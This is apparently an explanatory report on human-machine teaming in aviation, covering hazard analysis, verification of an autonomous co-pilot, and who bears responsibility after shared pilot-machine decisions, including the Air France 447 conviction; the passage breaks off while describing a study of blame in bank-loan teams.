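The King Air that landed itself near Denver had an approved autoland system and two licensed pilots, but neither the approval nor the licences showed how safely two alert pilots would work with the system. A pilot who has passed every check and a machine that meets its specification may still fail as a team, as happened over Überlingen.

### What safety assessments assume about the crew

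For each possible failure of a new aircraft, safety analysts describe how they expect the crew to respond and what would happen to the aircraft and the people on board. According to Neogi and colleagues, these descriptions implicitly assume a traditional crew.

Analysts can often predict how two airline pilots would respond, because airlines have decades of experience with two-pilot crews. There is no comparable experience with a pilot and a machine co-pilot, or with one person supervising six air taxis.

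Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and two pilots recover from it 999 times out of 1,000. The fault then causes an accident once in 100 million hours. If a lone pilot with a machine recovers only nine times out of ten, the same fault causes an accident once in a million hours, although the equipment fails no more often. A manufacturer that reused the two-pilot recovery rate in the new assessment would understate this risk a hundredfold.

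An industry standards group has begun drafting guidance on how human-factors specialists and safety analysts should work together on these descriptions. Neogi and colleagues expect more of the descriptions to have to come from new experiments, because past flights can't supply them.

### NASA's research agenda

*Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025) calls for research on the five topics below. The evidence suggested for each topic is an inference, drawn partly from the same five researchers' other paper.

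| Topic | Open question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-team performance | How safely do pilot and machine complete a flight together? | Comparisons with two-pilot crews facing the same failures |
| New role allocations | What changes when a task or a responsibility moves? | The same flights with different divisions of work, counting the monitoring each one adds |
| Human resilience | Can the pilot still save a flight when something unplanned happens? | Records of everyday successes, and simulator failures that pilots don't expect |
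| AI components | Does the software do its job, and is it harmless when it does something else? | Tests on unfamiliar inputs, and logs that investigators can use after an accident |
| Communication | Does the right message arrive clearly and in time? | Measurements of what busy pilots understood and did |

Comparisons are the most basic need, and the European experiment with lone A350 pilots did not include one.

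Human resilience is probably the hardest thing to test. A particular failure surprises a pilot only once, so each pilot provides only one fair trial of it.

A good result on one topic can also hide a problem in another. A machine that handled every routine radio call correctly would do well in a component test, even if this caused the pilot to lose track of nearby traffic.

Neogi and colleagues point out that the research needed also depends on aviation's goal. If the goal is full autonomy, researchers need to learn when machines can cope with surprises alone. If it is the safest division of work between people and machines, they need to learn what people contribute and how to preserve it.

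### Hazard analysis for teams

Engineers can look for dangerous situations before they build anything. Nancy Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers accidents in which no component has failed.

Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, such as a collision. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command what and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, not give it, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

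*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) examines an operator who approves plans that software proposes for a group of drones. One danger is that the operator approves a plan too late for it to work. This could happen if the software updates the plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing it, even though both the operator and the software are doing their jobs.

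STPA gives less guidance on commands that are dangerous only in combination. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) laid the groundwork for an extension called STPA-Teaming in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*. They identified nine dynamics, or ways that controllers (people or machines) work together. The table's illustrative examples involve a pilot who drops water on a wildfire while a drone scouts ahead.

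| Dynamic | Example |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Pilot and drone have matching information about where each will fly |
| Lateral coordination | The drone tells the pilot directly that it is about to turn |
| Mutually closing control loops | The drone guides the aircraft to the fire and the pilot releases the water |
| Shared authority | Either of them can order the drone out of the drop area |
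| Transfer of authority | The pilot gives the drone the job of keeping the two aircraft apart |
| Dynamic authority | The drone may choose its own height, except during a drop |
| Dynamic hierarchy | The drone normally follows the pilot but directs the run over the fire |
| Dynamic membership | A second drone joins |
| Dynamic connectivity | A ridge blocks the radio link |

Suppose the loss this team must prevent is a collision. In the control structure, the pilot flies the aeroplane, the drone's software flies the drone, and they report their positions to each other by radio. The two aircraft are approaching each other at the same height, and either can climb.

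| Pilot | Drone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holds height | Holds height | Collision course |
| Climbs | Holds height | Safe |
| Holds height | Climbs | Safe |
| Climbs | Climbs | Still too close |

An analyst who looked at the pilot and the drone separately could miss the danger, because climbing is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. The first row shows a gap, because the pilot and the drone each leave the job to the other, while the last row shows an overlap, in which both do the job and their actions cancel out.

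A transfer can fail because of its timing. Suppose the aircraft are 800 metres apart and closing at 90 metres per second, and the pilot tells the drone to keep clear. The drone climbs at 5 metres per second and needs to be 30 metres higher when they pass. If it starts at once, it will be 44 metres higher. If it takes over the task four seconds after the pilot gives it up, it will be only 24 metres higher.

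Authority and responsibility would not match if the software alone chose the drone's height while the pilot was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. The pilot would then have to monitor a drone they could not direct.

The analysts next ask why each combination might occur. For instance, both might climb because the radio link failed. One remedy is a rule that only the drone changes height, which works without a radio. The engineers would then have to consider what happens when the drone can't climb.

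If two controllers can each give two commands, there are 16 combinations of commands given and not given, plus eight orders in which commands can start and stop. With five controllers and four commands each, there are about a million combinations. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin therefore developed an algorithm that groups similar cases and automates part of the search.

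Kopeikin tried the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of danger that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. Bishop, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, used it on an early design for laser links between aircraft and also found flaws in coordination. These results are promising, but any method might find something new on a second look at the same system, and Leveson supervised both theses.

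Kopeikin and colleagues also classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, ranging from drone light shows to a ground operator helping a single pilot. Designers were using all nine dynamics, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than those already flying. The sample came mostly from papers on teaming, and the researchers warn that it doesn't represent all aerospace systems. Proposed systems may also include features that engineers drop before the system enters service. The survey is still a good reason to develop methods for analysing these interactions before such aircraft fly.

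A simpler review reveals some problems. Kirwan and colleagues say each of their analyses takes one to five days and works best when licensed staff can try a mock-up. For the runway assistant, they found that a controller starting a shift would need a briefing on it, and that unannounced flying-school traffic would not automatically join the assistant's sequence.

### Verifying an autonomous co-pilot

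Once engineers know which actions would be dangerous, they can try to prove that the team will never take them. Formal verification uses logic to check every situation that a mathematical model allows, whereas a test checks one situation at a time.

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues applied it to a rule-based co-pilot for an air taxi, in a project led by Collins Aerospace. In one scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The co-pilot compares the GPS position with positions from a laser sensor and an inertial sensor, and warns the pilot that GPS is unreliable. It may switch sensors only if the pilot agrees and a reliable alternative is available.

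The researchers first wrote rules for how the pilot and the co-pilot should each behave, including that the pilot answers every warning. They then proved properties the team would have if both followed these rules. For example, the aircraft would keep using an unreliable sensor only if the pilot had rejected the warning, the fault had just appeared, or there had been no reliable alternative.

They still had to show that the actual co-pilot behaved as they had specified. They translated its rules into a form that a program called a model checker could analyse, and ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on an aborted landing.

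This work and the simulations exposed nine errors, five of them in the co-pilot's design. For instance, the co-pilot did not check that a sensor was reliable before recommending it. The checking itself could also go wrong, as when one incorrectly declared variable caused the model checker to accept properties it should have rejected.

The proofs also depend on the model's definitions, which count a sensor as reliable if it roughly agrees with at least one other. If two faulty sensors agreed, they would count as reliable and a correct third sensor would not, as happened with the frozen sensors over Bilbao. The aircraft could then be in the wrong place even though it had every proven property.

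Another weak point is the assumption that the pilot always responds. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, modelled a pilot who doesn't always respond, and two of the team's properties failed. One was that the pilot responds. The other concerned unreliable sensors, and it failed because the aircraft kept using a bad sensor while a good one was available.

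In their newer design, the co-pilot can switch sensors itself if the pilot doesn't answer within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. An air taxi at 60 knots travels about 150 metres in five seconds. The co-pilot no longer has to wait for an answer, but a pilot who was too busy to give one may also fail to notice that the co-pilot has switched.

The project also gave the co-pilot a learned alert threshold. The co-pilot always warns about the most serious errors and never about normal ones. For two levels in between, it learns when to warn from whether the pilot agrees with its warnings. These fixed limits are sensible because they prevent pilots from training the co-pilot to ignore the most serious errors.

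Neogi and colleagues report 50 training trials that used scripted answers in place of a real pilot. After about 35 trials, the learned value for giving an alert settled near 1.70 and the value for staying silent near −1.60. The researchers judged by eye when to stop, and the method was sensitive to its starting values.

A simplified learning rule (not the project's own) shows how this can happen. Suppose each answer in favour of an alert changes its value like this:

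new value = old value + 0.05 × (2 − old value)

After 35 such answers, a value that started at 1 has reached 1.83, while one that started at −1 has reached 1.50. Both look settled because they now change by less than 0.03 per answer. But if the co-pilot needed 1.6 to give an alert, it would warn the pilot only in the first case.

The co-pilot gave fewer false alarms when it could learn separate preferences for different sensor errors and phases of flight, but this would require more training. Three sensors, two alert levels and four phases make 24 cases, and at 35 answers each, a pilot would have to respond to 840 alerts. Real pilots are less consistent than a script, and may reject a useful warning because they are busy.

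The project proved its requirements again for the version that learns. Those proofs can show that the co-pilot stays within its limits, but not that it has learned a good threshold.

### What experiments have measured

Experiments could test whether pilots answer such warnings, but most experiments on mixed teams have measured other things. O'Neill summarises his group's review of 76 studies in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*. Of these studies, 70 measured performance, 39 workload, 24 trust, 23 situation awareness and 15 coordination. Only six examined shared mental models, although researchers often cite these as a reason to treat machines as teammates.

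Average performance is a poor guide to safety. A team that scores 95 on 99 flights and zero on the hundredth, because it crashes, averages about 94. A team that scores 90 on every flight has a lower average, but passengers should choose it because it doesn't crash.

O'Neill also notes that researchers almost never studied how these measures change over time, and often did not test why a design helped or hurt. A trust rating at the end of a session can't show whether trust collapsed after the machine's first mistake. Researchers also mixed up measurements of individuals and teams. A pilot's workload might fall, for example, only because a ground operator's rises.

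The review found that mixed teams tended to perform worse than all-human ones, and that training the members to work as a team consistently helped. The quality of communication mattered more consistently than the amount.

Newer reviews support some of this. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, which draws on research with remotely piloted aircraft, reports that mixed teams coordinate less well, especially during unexpected events. It links the poorer coordination to machines that fail to anticipate what their teammates need. O'Neill's review found that more autonomous machines tended to get better results, but *From testbeds to high-stakes work* concludes that more autonomy is neither always better nor always worse. The newer conclusion is more useful to a cockpit designer because it directs attention to how people and machines share control and whether the person can still follow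 what is happening.

### From the laboratory to real flights

O'Neill describes the studies he reviewed as laboratory work in which temporary student teams did low-stakes simulated tasks. Temporary teams are somewhat realistic, since airline pilots often fly with someone they have just met, but students lack those pilots' shared training. Student experiments can reveal general habits, such as checking a reliable machine less often, but they can't show how often trained pilots would make the same mistake.

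Experiments in which a hidden person plays the machine let researchers test an idea before anyone has built the software, and can show whether pilots would want such a partner. However, the hidden person understands context and makes human mistakes, so researchers learn little about how pilots would cope with a machine that speaks fluently and then makes an error no human colleague would make.

Tests with airline pilots in a realistic simulator provide much better evidence, particularly when researchers compare two designs. SafeTeam, an EU project, planned to have several cockpit crews try an assistant that warns of unstable approaches, according to CORDIS's *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation*. A few crews can reveal that a warning is confusing or comes too late. But the crews know researchers are watching and probably expect something to go wrong, and a simulator session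 can't reproduce years of uneventful flights.

Simulators also can't easily show that a dangerous mistake is rare. If *n* crews all handle a failure safely, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With nine crews, *p* is 28 percent. Researchers could show that fewer than one crew in 1,000 would fail only if about 3,000 crews in a row succeeded.

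Some of the evidence will therefore have to come from real operations. Neogi and colleagues recommend starting with work such as firefighting and hurricane relief, where the people exposed to unknown risks also have a lot to gain. Operators would collect data to catch problems before they caused accidents. This seems reasonable, but a firefighting flight has little in common with a night cruise over the Atlantic, so a good safety record in one would be limited evidence about the other. It would also take about three million accident-free flight hours to show, with the same confidence, that the rate was below one per million hours.

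## What responsibility requires when a decision is shared

A pilot and a machine with three million accident-free hours could still have an accident. Who was responsible would depend on what "responsible" means and on what the pilot knew and could do at the time.

Suppose an airliner has a single pilot and a machine assistant that recommends diversion airports. One night an engine begins to lose oil. The assistant recommends the nearest airport, which has a 2,000-metre runway, and the pilot accepts. Another airport, ten minutes further on, has a dry runway 2,800 metres long. The aircraft needs 1,700 metres to stop on a dry runway, but it needs 2,200 at the nearest airport because heavy rain has left standing water on the runway. The assistant's weather report is two hours old and doesn't include the rain. The tower has closed for the night, so no controller warns the pilot. The aircraft runs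 off the end of the runway, injuring twelve passengers.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an imaginary sea captain who was responsible for his passengers' safety, but got drunk and was responsible for the loss of his ship. The first "responsible" means that the captain had a duty, and the second means that he caused the loss.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. The rain, the old weather report and the pilot's acceptance all contributed to the overrun, though nobody would blame the rain. Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a job. As commander, the pilot had to choose a suitable airport, and the airline had to provide working equipment. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. Legal responsibility concerns whether a court can punish someone or make them pay, and it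 can fall on a company that did nothing blameworthy.

A party often has one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. The pilot could have helped cause the accident without neglecting any duty or deserving any blame, while the airline still had to compensate the passengers. Being in command therefore does not by itself mean the pilot is to blame.

### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have had enough control over what happened, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing.

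Being able to reject the assistant's advice gave the pilot control only if the pilot could also recognise a reason to reject it and had time to do so. Ignorance excuses a person unless they are at fault for it. For example, a pilot who skipped the training session on old weather reports can't use the resulting ignorance as a defence.

The table varies the accident. In the last two versions an engine fire replaces the oil leak, leaving ninety seconds to choose an airport.

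| Time | What the assistant showed | Could the pilot have known? | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Three airports, with the age of each weather report | Yes, easily | Mainly the pilot |
| 20 minutes | One airport, with the age of the report on another page | Yes, by looking | The pilot for not looking, and the designers for hiding it |
| 20 minutes | Three airports, with the old report wrongly marked as current | No | Whoever was at fault for the wrong label |
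| 20 minutes | Three airports, all with short runways | Only by consulting a chart | The designers, and the pilot if checking the chart was part of the job |
| 90 seconds | Three airports, with a full page of reasons | Not in the time | Those who expected a lone pilot to read it |
| 90 seconds | One airport and no reasons | No | The designers and the airline, if anyone |

The pilot can reject the advice in every version, so the existence of an override doesn't settle who is to blame.

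An explanation can also increase the pilot's responsibility, because someone who ignores a visible warning has less of an excuse. This gives manufacturers an incentive to fill the screen with caveats, which would help them defend themselves after an accident even if no pilot could read them in an emergency.

What a pilot should have known depends partly on what other trained pilots would have noticed. In the Hamburg diversion experiment, for example, most of the pilots who saw finished recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover. If most competent pilots would make the same mistake with the same display, it is hard to justify blaming the one who happened to be flying.

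### EASA's position on Level 2

At Level 2 the machine can make some decisions itself. According to EASA's 2024 concept paper, the human user "consistently remains accountable for the operations", and the arrangements for accountability are unaffected compared with current practice. The reasoning seems to be:

1. At Level 2, the machine receives only part of the authority over the flight.
2. The pilot oversees everything the machine does and can override it at any time.
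3. Someone with full oversight and an override remains accountable for the operation.
4. The pilot is already accountable for the operation today.
5. Level 2 therefore leaves accountability as it is.

EASA states the first two premises and the conclusion, and the argument needs the other two to connect them.

The second premise is about control, and one of EASA's examples doesn't quite fit it. Boeing is researching a system that taxis an airliner between the runway and the gate. The crew can override the system at any time, except that it reads the controller's instructions back over the radio without asking the crew first. EASA acknowledges that this gives the system some authority of its own, which is a feature of Level 2B, but classifies it as Level 2A, the closest match.

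If the machine reads back "cross the runway" when the controller said to stop short of it, the crew are accountable for a message they did not send, but they can correct it before the aircraft reaches the runway. A captain today can't stop a first officer's mistaken readback either, so this example does little to weaken EASA's claim.

Proxima is an imaginary co-pilot for large airliners with one pilot, which EASA invented because it knew of no convincing real example of Level 2. It would configure the aircraft, monitor the pilot for signs of overload and step in when appropriate. It would also make certain decisions, which would partly reduce the commander's authority. The commander would keep much the same responsibilities as in a two-pilot crew but have no human colleague to help, so it is hard to describe this arrangement as current practice.

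Knowledge is the weaker point, because full oversight requires the pilot to notice when the machine is wrong. EASA accepts reliance on a machine if the user can still oversee it, but treats reliance beyond that as over-reliance, and applicants have to test that users can perform this oversight. This makes EASA's position more reasonable than it first appears, since it holds the pilot accountable only for a system that has passed such a test. However, a test shows that pilots can usually oversee the machine, and experiments on monitoring give reason to doubt that every pilot can do so when it fails. In the overrun, the weather report had a false label, so nobody could have overseen it.

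The best defence of EASA's position starts with the benefits of giving one person a clear duty. If the pilot, the airline and the software company shared the duty of choosing the airport, each might leave the final check to another. Passengers and controllers also need to know whose decision counts. In addition, pilots choose to become commanders. They train for the role, receive higher pay for it, and can refuse to take an aircraft they consider unsafe.

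This is a good argument for giving the pilot the duty to choose, check and later explain the decision, but it doesn't show that the pilot deserves blame whenever the choice turns out badly. Agreeing to command a flight doesn't mean accepting blame for faults that no pilot could detect, and a junior pilot who refuses to fly with an approved system may lose their job. EASA may not be claiming that the pilot deserves such blame, since it says that parts of accountability fall outside its remit.

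Pilots' unions want people to have both authority and responsibility, which would at least keep the two together. But if pilots keep the responsibility and lose the authority, the unions' position would leave their members to take the blame.

EASA has since put more emphasis on whether the human's role is workable. In its September 2026 conference paper, it warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the human at Level 2B as "predominantly responsible" under the 2026 draft. That would be slightly weaker than the 2024 wording, though the phrase may be the blogger's own. For Level 3, where there may be no human supervisor, the 2024 paper had already said that accountability would need to be rethought.

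### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that if nobody is overseeing a machine, there may be nobody to blame for what it does. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. But a machine that learns from experience can come to behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Since the machine itself cannot deserve blame, no one will be responsible for some harms, which Matthias called a responsibility gap.

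His argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in service, whereas regulators plan to start with frozen networks, which don't. But a frozen network can still behave in ways its makers did not expect. For example, the assistant might have had up-to-date images of the runway but mistaken the standing water for dry tarmac because of an unusual reflection that careful testing had not revealed. The pilot would have had no reason to doubt it, and the engineers would have done their work well.

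Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who wrote about military robots in 2016, would say this leaves nothing to worry about. In their view, the overrun was an accident like many others, for which nobody is to blame, unless the engineers and regulators failed to keep the risk to a tolerable level, in which case they are to blame for that failure.

Their reply works well in aviation because regulators already set tolerable failure rates. Suppose an airline knows that one recommendation in 100,000 will be dangerously wrong, and its pilots use 50,000 a year. It can't predict which recommendation will fail, but it can expect a failure about every two years. The airline is then responsible for deciding to run that risk, even though no one foresaw the particular mistake. But the failure rate of a new system may be unknown, especially on inputs unlike its training data.

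Others accept that there is a gap in responsibility and want to fill it. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficient rank agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. An airline executive could do the same for a cockpit assistant. The executive would have a strong reason to ask hard questions before buying it, and more say over the purchase than any pilot. A promise to answer for a harm creates a duty to explain, apologise and put things right, but it can't make someone guilty of the harm.

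In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four responsibility gaps: blame, explaining oneself to those affected, public accountability, and the duty to prevent future harm. This distinction seems the most useful response to Matthias. After an overrun that no one could have foreseen, passengers can reasonably accept that no one is to blame, but they still need an explanation and someone whose job is to prevent another overrun.

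### Many hands

Often, many people contribute to a decision, and each can say that someone else was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on government officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996.

The old weather report could easily have such a history. A data supplier starts sending updates every two hours instead of every thirty minutes and announces the change in a newsletter. A designer removes the time of the report from the main screen because test pilots complained about clutter. The airline cuts its training on the assistant from a day to an hour. The regulator approves the system based on tests with fresh data. None of these decisions would have caused the overrun alone, and nobody involved knows about all of them.

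Responsibility for a shared decision can be hard to trace even when the machine doesn't learn, because control and knowledge are spread across several organisations. There is no fixed amount of blame to divide among the parties, so a designer's carelessness doesn't reduce a careless pilot's blame. Nor does the difficulty of tracing responsibility justify blaming a pilot who did nothing wrong, just because the pilot made the last decision and is easy to identify.

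The practical remedy is to assign duties before anything goes wrong. If the contract required the supplier to warn the airline about slower updates and a named engineer to assess the effect, investigators would know whose omission to examine.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into a philosophical account with two conditions.

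The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons. If the pilot has good reason to avoid a flooded runway, the recommendation should change when the runway floods. The assistant with the old report fails this condition because its advice did not change when it rained. It would also fail if it favoured the nearest airport because the airline had a cheap maintenance contract there.

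Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and its possible effects. That person must also understand that others could justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. A pilot with an hour's training may not qualify, but the engineer who chose the update interval might.

An override is neither necessary nor sufficient for control in this sense. Auto GCAS, which pulls an F-16 away from the ground, starts without the pilot's approval but still acts in line with the pilot's reasons. The single pilot could override the diversion assistant but lacked the information to do so sensibly.

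The account has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't settle whose reasons should take priority when people's reasons conflict, as when the captain wants a longer runway and the airline wants a shorter delay. Second, the tracing condition requires only one suitable person, so a company could try to meet it by putting a pilot through a short course and getting a signature. The condition works best if the person who understands the system also has the power to change it.

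### Air France 447 and the moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone" when a machine fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame for a failure he or she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Air France flight 447 was one of her main examples.

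On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Its captain was on a rest break and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, but none of the three pilots recognised the stall in time. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than three minutes after he returned, killing all 228 people on board.

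The stall warning made things worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The official investigation blamed a combination of the frozen probes and the co-pilots' failure to react properly to the stall, according to MercoPress' *Air France and Airbus found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* (2026). Much of the press coverage focused on pilots who had apparently forgotten how to fly. Elish objected that the automation had helped create that ignorance, because it did nearly all the flying in cruise and left the pilots little practice at high altitude. It then returned control to them in a storm, with confusing signals. The public blamed the pilots even though they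 had shared control with the automation.

There are good objections to her reading. The controls worked throughout, and the pilot flying held the nose up for much of the descent, so the crew had control in the ordinary sense. They lacked knowledge, which supports a different excuse. The automation had also switched itself off, so the pilots weren't blamed for a machine's decision. The investigators looked beyond the crew too, and made recommendations about training and cockpit displays. Finally, a negligent pilot could also claim to be a moral crumple zone, so the label can't establish that the blame is unfair. One still has to ask what the pilot knew and could do.

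Elish's point about displays and training still holds despite these objections, and it became central to the criminal case. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but appeal judges sent Airbus and Air France to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found some acts of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal, although they had asked for it at trial.

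On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros, according to the court's summary (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Relatives and their lawyers cared much more about the conviction than about the fine.

The court listed six faults in Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), four by Airbus and two by Air France:

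- Airbus did not provide a cockpit message explaining the failure in its first seconds.
- It had not introduced a suitable stall-recovery procedure before the accident, although experts said the aircraft could still have recovered at 35,000 feet.
- It rated the failure of the probes "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft.
- It was slow to tell airlines about the danger.
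- Air France did not train its pilots adequately for this failure.
- It made too little use of its own crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

The court held that each fault contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. It rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes had broken the chain of causation. Most of these faults deprived the crew of knowledge, one of the two conditions for responsibility.

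The appeal court did not rule out errors by the pilots, but presiding judge Sylvie Madec said that "nothing can be held against them", according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). She also called Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible". These statements are compatible if the pilots' actions helped cause the crash but only the companies were at fault.

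Causation is the most debatable part of the judgment. CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026) explains that prosecutors had to prove both negligence and how it led to the crash. Nobody can test whether a better message on the screen would have prevented it. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and kept control, which suggests the failure did not make a crash inevitable. But those incidents had also given the companies warning, and a crew should not need more luck or skill than others to survive a known fault.

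The conviction complicates Elish's argument that operators absorb the blame, since the pilots were not the ones condemned. However, it took almost seventeen years, and Airbus had emphasised what it saw as the crew's erratic behaviour. The French pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed the conviction in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) as an essential step in recognising who was responsible. Elish's crumple zone seems to describe how people tend to explain accidents at first, a tendency that a long investigation can correct.

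Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews questions of law. Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. It does, but the contradiction doesn't show which court was right. As of early October 2026, there is no reported decision on the appeal.

### Choosing a forced-landing site in advance

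Pilots have almost no part in some decisions because engineers made them years earlier. If an air taxi loses power over a city, there may be only seconds to pick a landing site, and its software has to compare the danger to people on board with the danger to people below.

Suppose four people are on board and the software can reach a sports field or a reservoir. At the field, each occupant has a 5 percent chance of dying, and there is a 10 percent chance of hitting and killing a group of four people on the ground. At the reservoir, each occupant has a 20 percent chance of dying, and nobody is below. If *w* is the weight given to a death on the ground relative to one on board, the expected harm is:

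field = (4 × 0.05) + (0.10 × 4 × *w*) = 0.2 + 0.4*w*

reservoir = 4 × 0.20 = 0.8

Who faced the danger would depend on the value of *w* in a settings file. If every death counts equally, *w* is 1 and the software chooses the field, because 0.6 is less than 0.8. If *w* is above 1.5, it chooses the reservoir.

The case for a higher weight is that passengers chose to fly and benefit from the flight, while people on the sports field did neither. A German government ethics commission took a similar view of automated driving in 2017, saying that those who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice people who are not involved. US flying rules already require pilots to stay high enough that an engine failure won't create undue hazard for people on the ground. But a passenger's life is worth as much as a bystander's, and someone who buys a ticket across town has hardly agreed to land in a reservoir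 to reduce the risk to strangers.

Poor data could matter more than the weight. If a match is on and the group contains twelve people, expected harm at the field rises to 1.4 with equal weights, and the reservoir is clearly better. Software using a map of average population would miss this. A pilot who could see the match should therefore be able to change the site if there is time.

If the pilot has only a few seconds and accepts the software's choice, the people who designed and approved the software are mainly responsible. They had years to think, knew the weight, and could have changed it. They are not necessarily to blame for every death, because someone may still die under a defensible policy, but they do have to justify that policy to people on the ground as well as to customers.

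Manufacturers have a reason to favour their customers. In surveys published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that protected the passengers. Air-taxi companies would probably face the same preference. A regulator should therefore set the weight given to passengers' safety relative to other people's, or at least the range in which it may fall, and publish the reasons before any emergency landing.

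## How people assign blame after a shared decision

After a crash, passengers, colleagues and the pilot will form their own views of who was at fault, even if a regulator has published its reasons in advance. Psychologists study these judgements by describing a failure that involved both a person and a machine and asking people how responsible each was. Such studies show how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should assign it.

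### When the machine narrows the choice

If a reliable assistant hides every airport it rates as unsafe, fewer pilots will choose a bad one, but a pilot who sees only one airport may not feel that the decision was theirs. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement with a simulated delivery drone.

The study recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of drone flights. After 30 seconds, a sound announced an emergency, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. In three of the four groups, a simulated AI had greyed out some of the actions, leaving four, two or one to choose from.

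The AI left the correct action available on each of the first nine flights. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced one. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for the crash.

People with one option chose correctly more often on the first nine flights, and decided faster, than people with two, four or six options. They also felt less responsible for the crash and were less inclined to think they had caused or understood it. The other three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how responsible they felt.

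The number of options had a large effect on how responsible participants felt. By a rough calculation from the test statistics, it accounts for about 36 percent of the variation in participants' ranked ratings of their own responsibility, but only about 4 percent for the system's. The paper's abstract reports no change in the system's share, while its results section reports a significant difference between one option and six. Ratings of the developer did not change significantly. Participants with one option therefore took less responsibility themselves without assigning most of the difference to anyone else.

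Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But accuracy improved only when no choice remained, so leaving people two options instead of six brought no measurable gain in safety. The choice on the last flight was also not meaningful, because every option led to a crash. People with several options still felt responsible for the crash, which suggests that the appearance of choice was enough to make them feel that way.

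A manufacturer could exploit this by showing a second, useless airport beside the recommended one. The researchers warn against such "pseudo-choices" and say they should not count as human oversight. The button to reject every action may also have been a pseudo-choice, as participants used it in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

### When the colleague is a machine

The drone experiment varied how much the machine left to the person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) instead varied whether the person's partner was an AI or a human. Its four online experiments, with 1,801 people in total, were about bank loans.

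In the first experiment, participants imagined approving loans with either an AI system or a colleague. They read that customers had complained of discrimination and that an internal audit had found their team responsible. The story did not show which member had made the mistake. Participants then rated how responsible they were on a scale from 0 to 100. Later experiments varied the mistake, and some asked how responsible another employee was instead of the participant.

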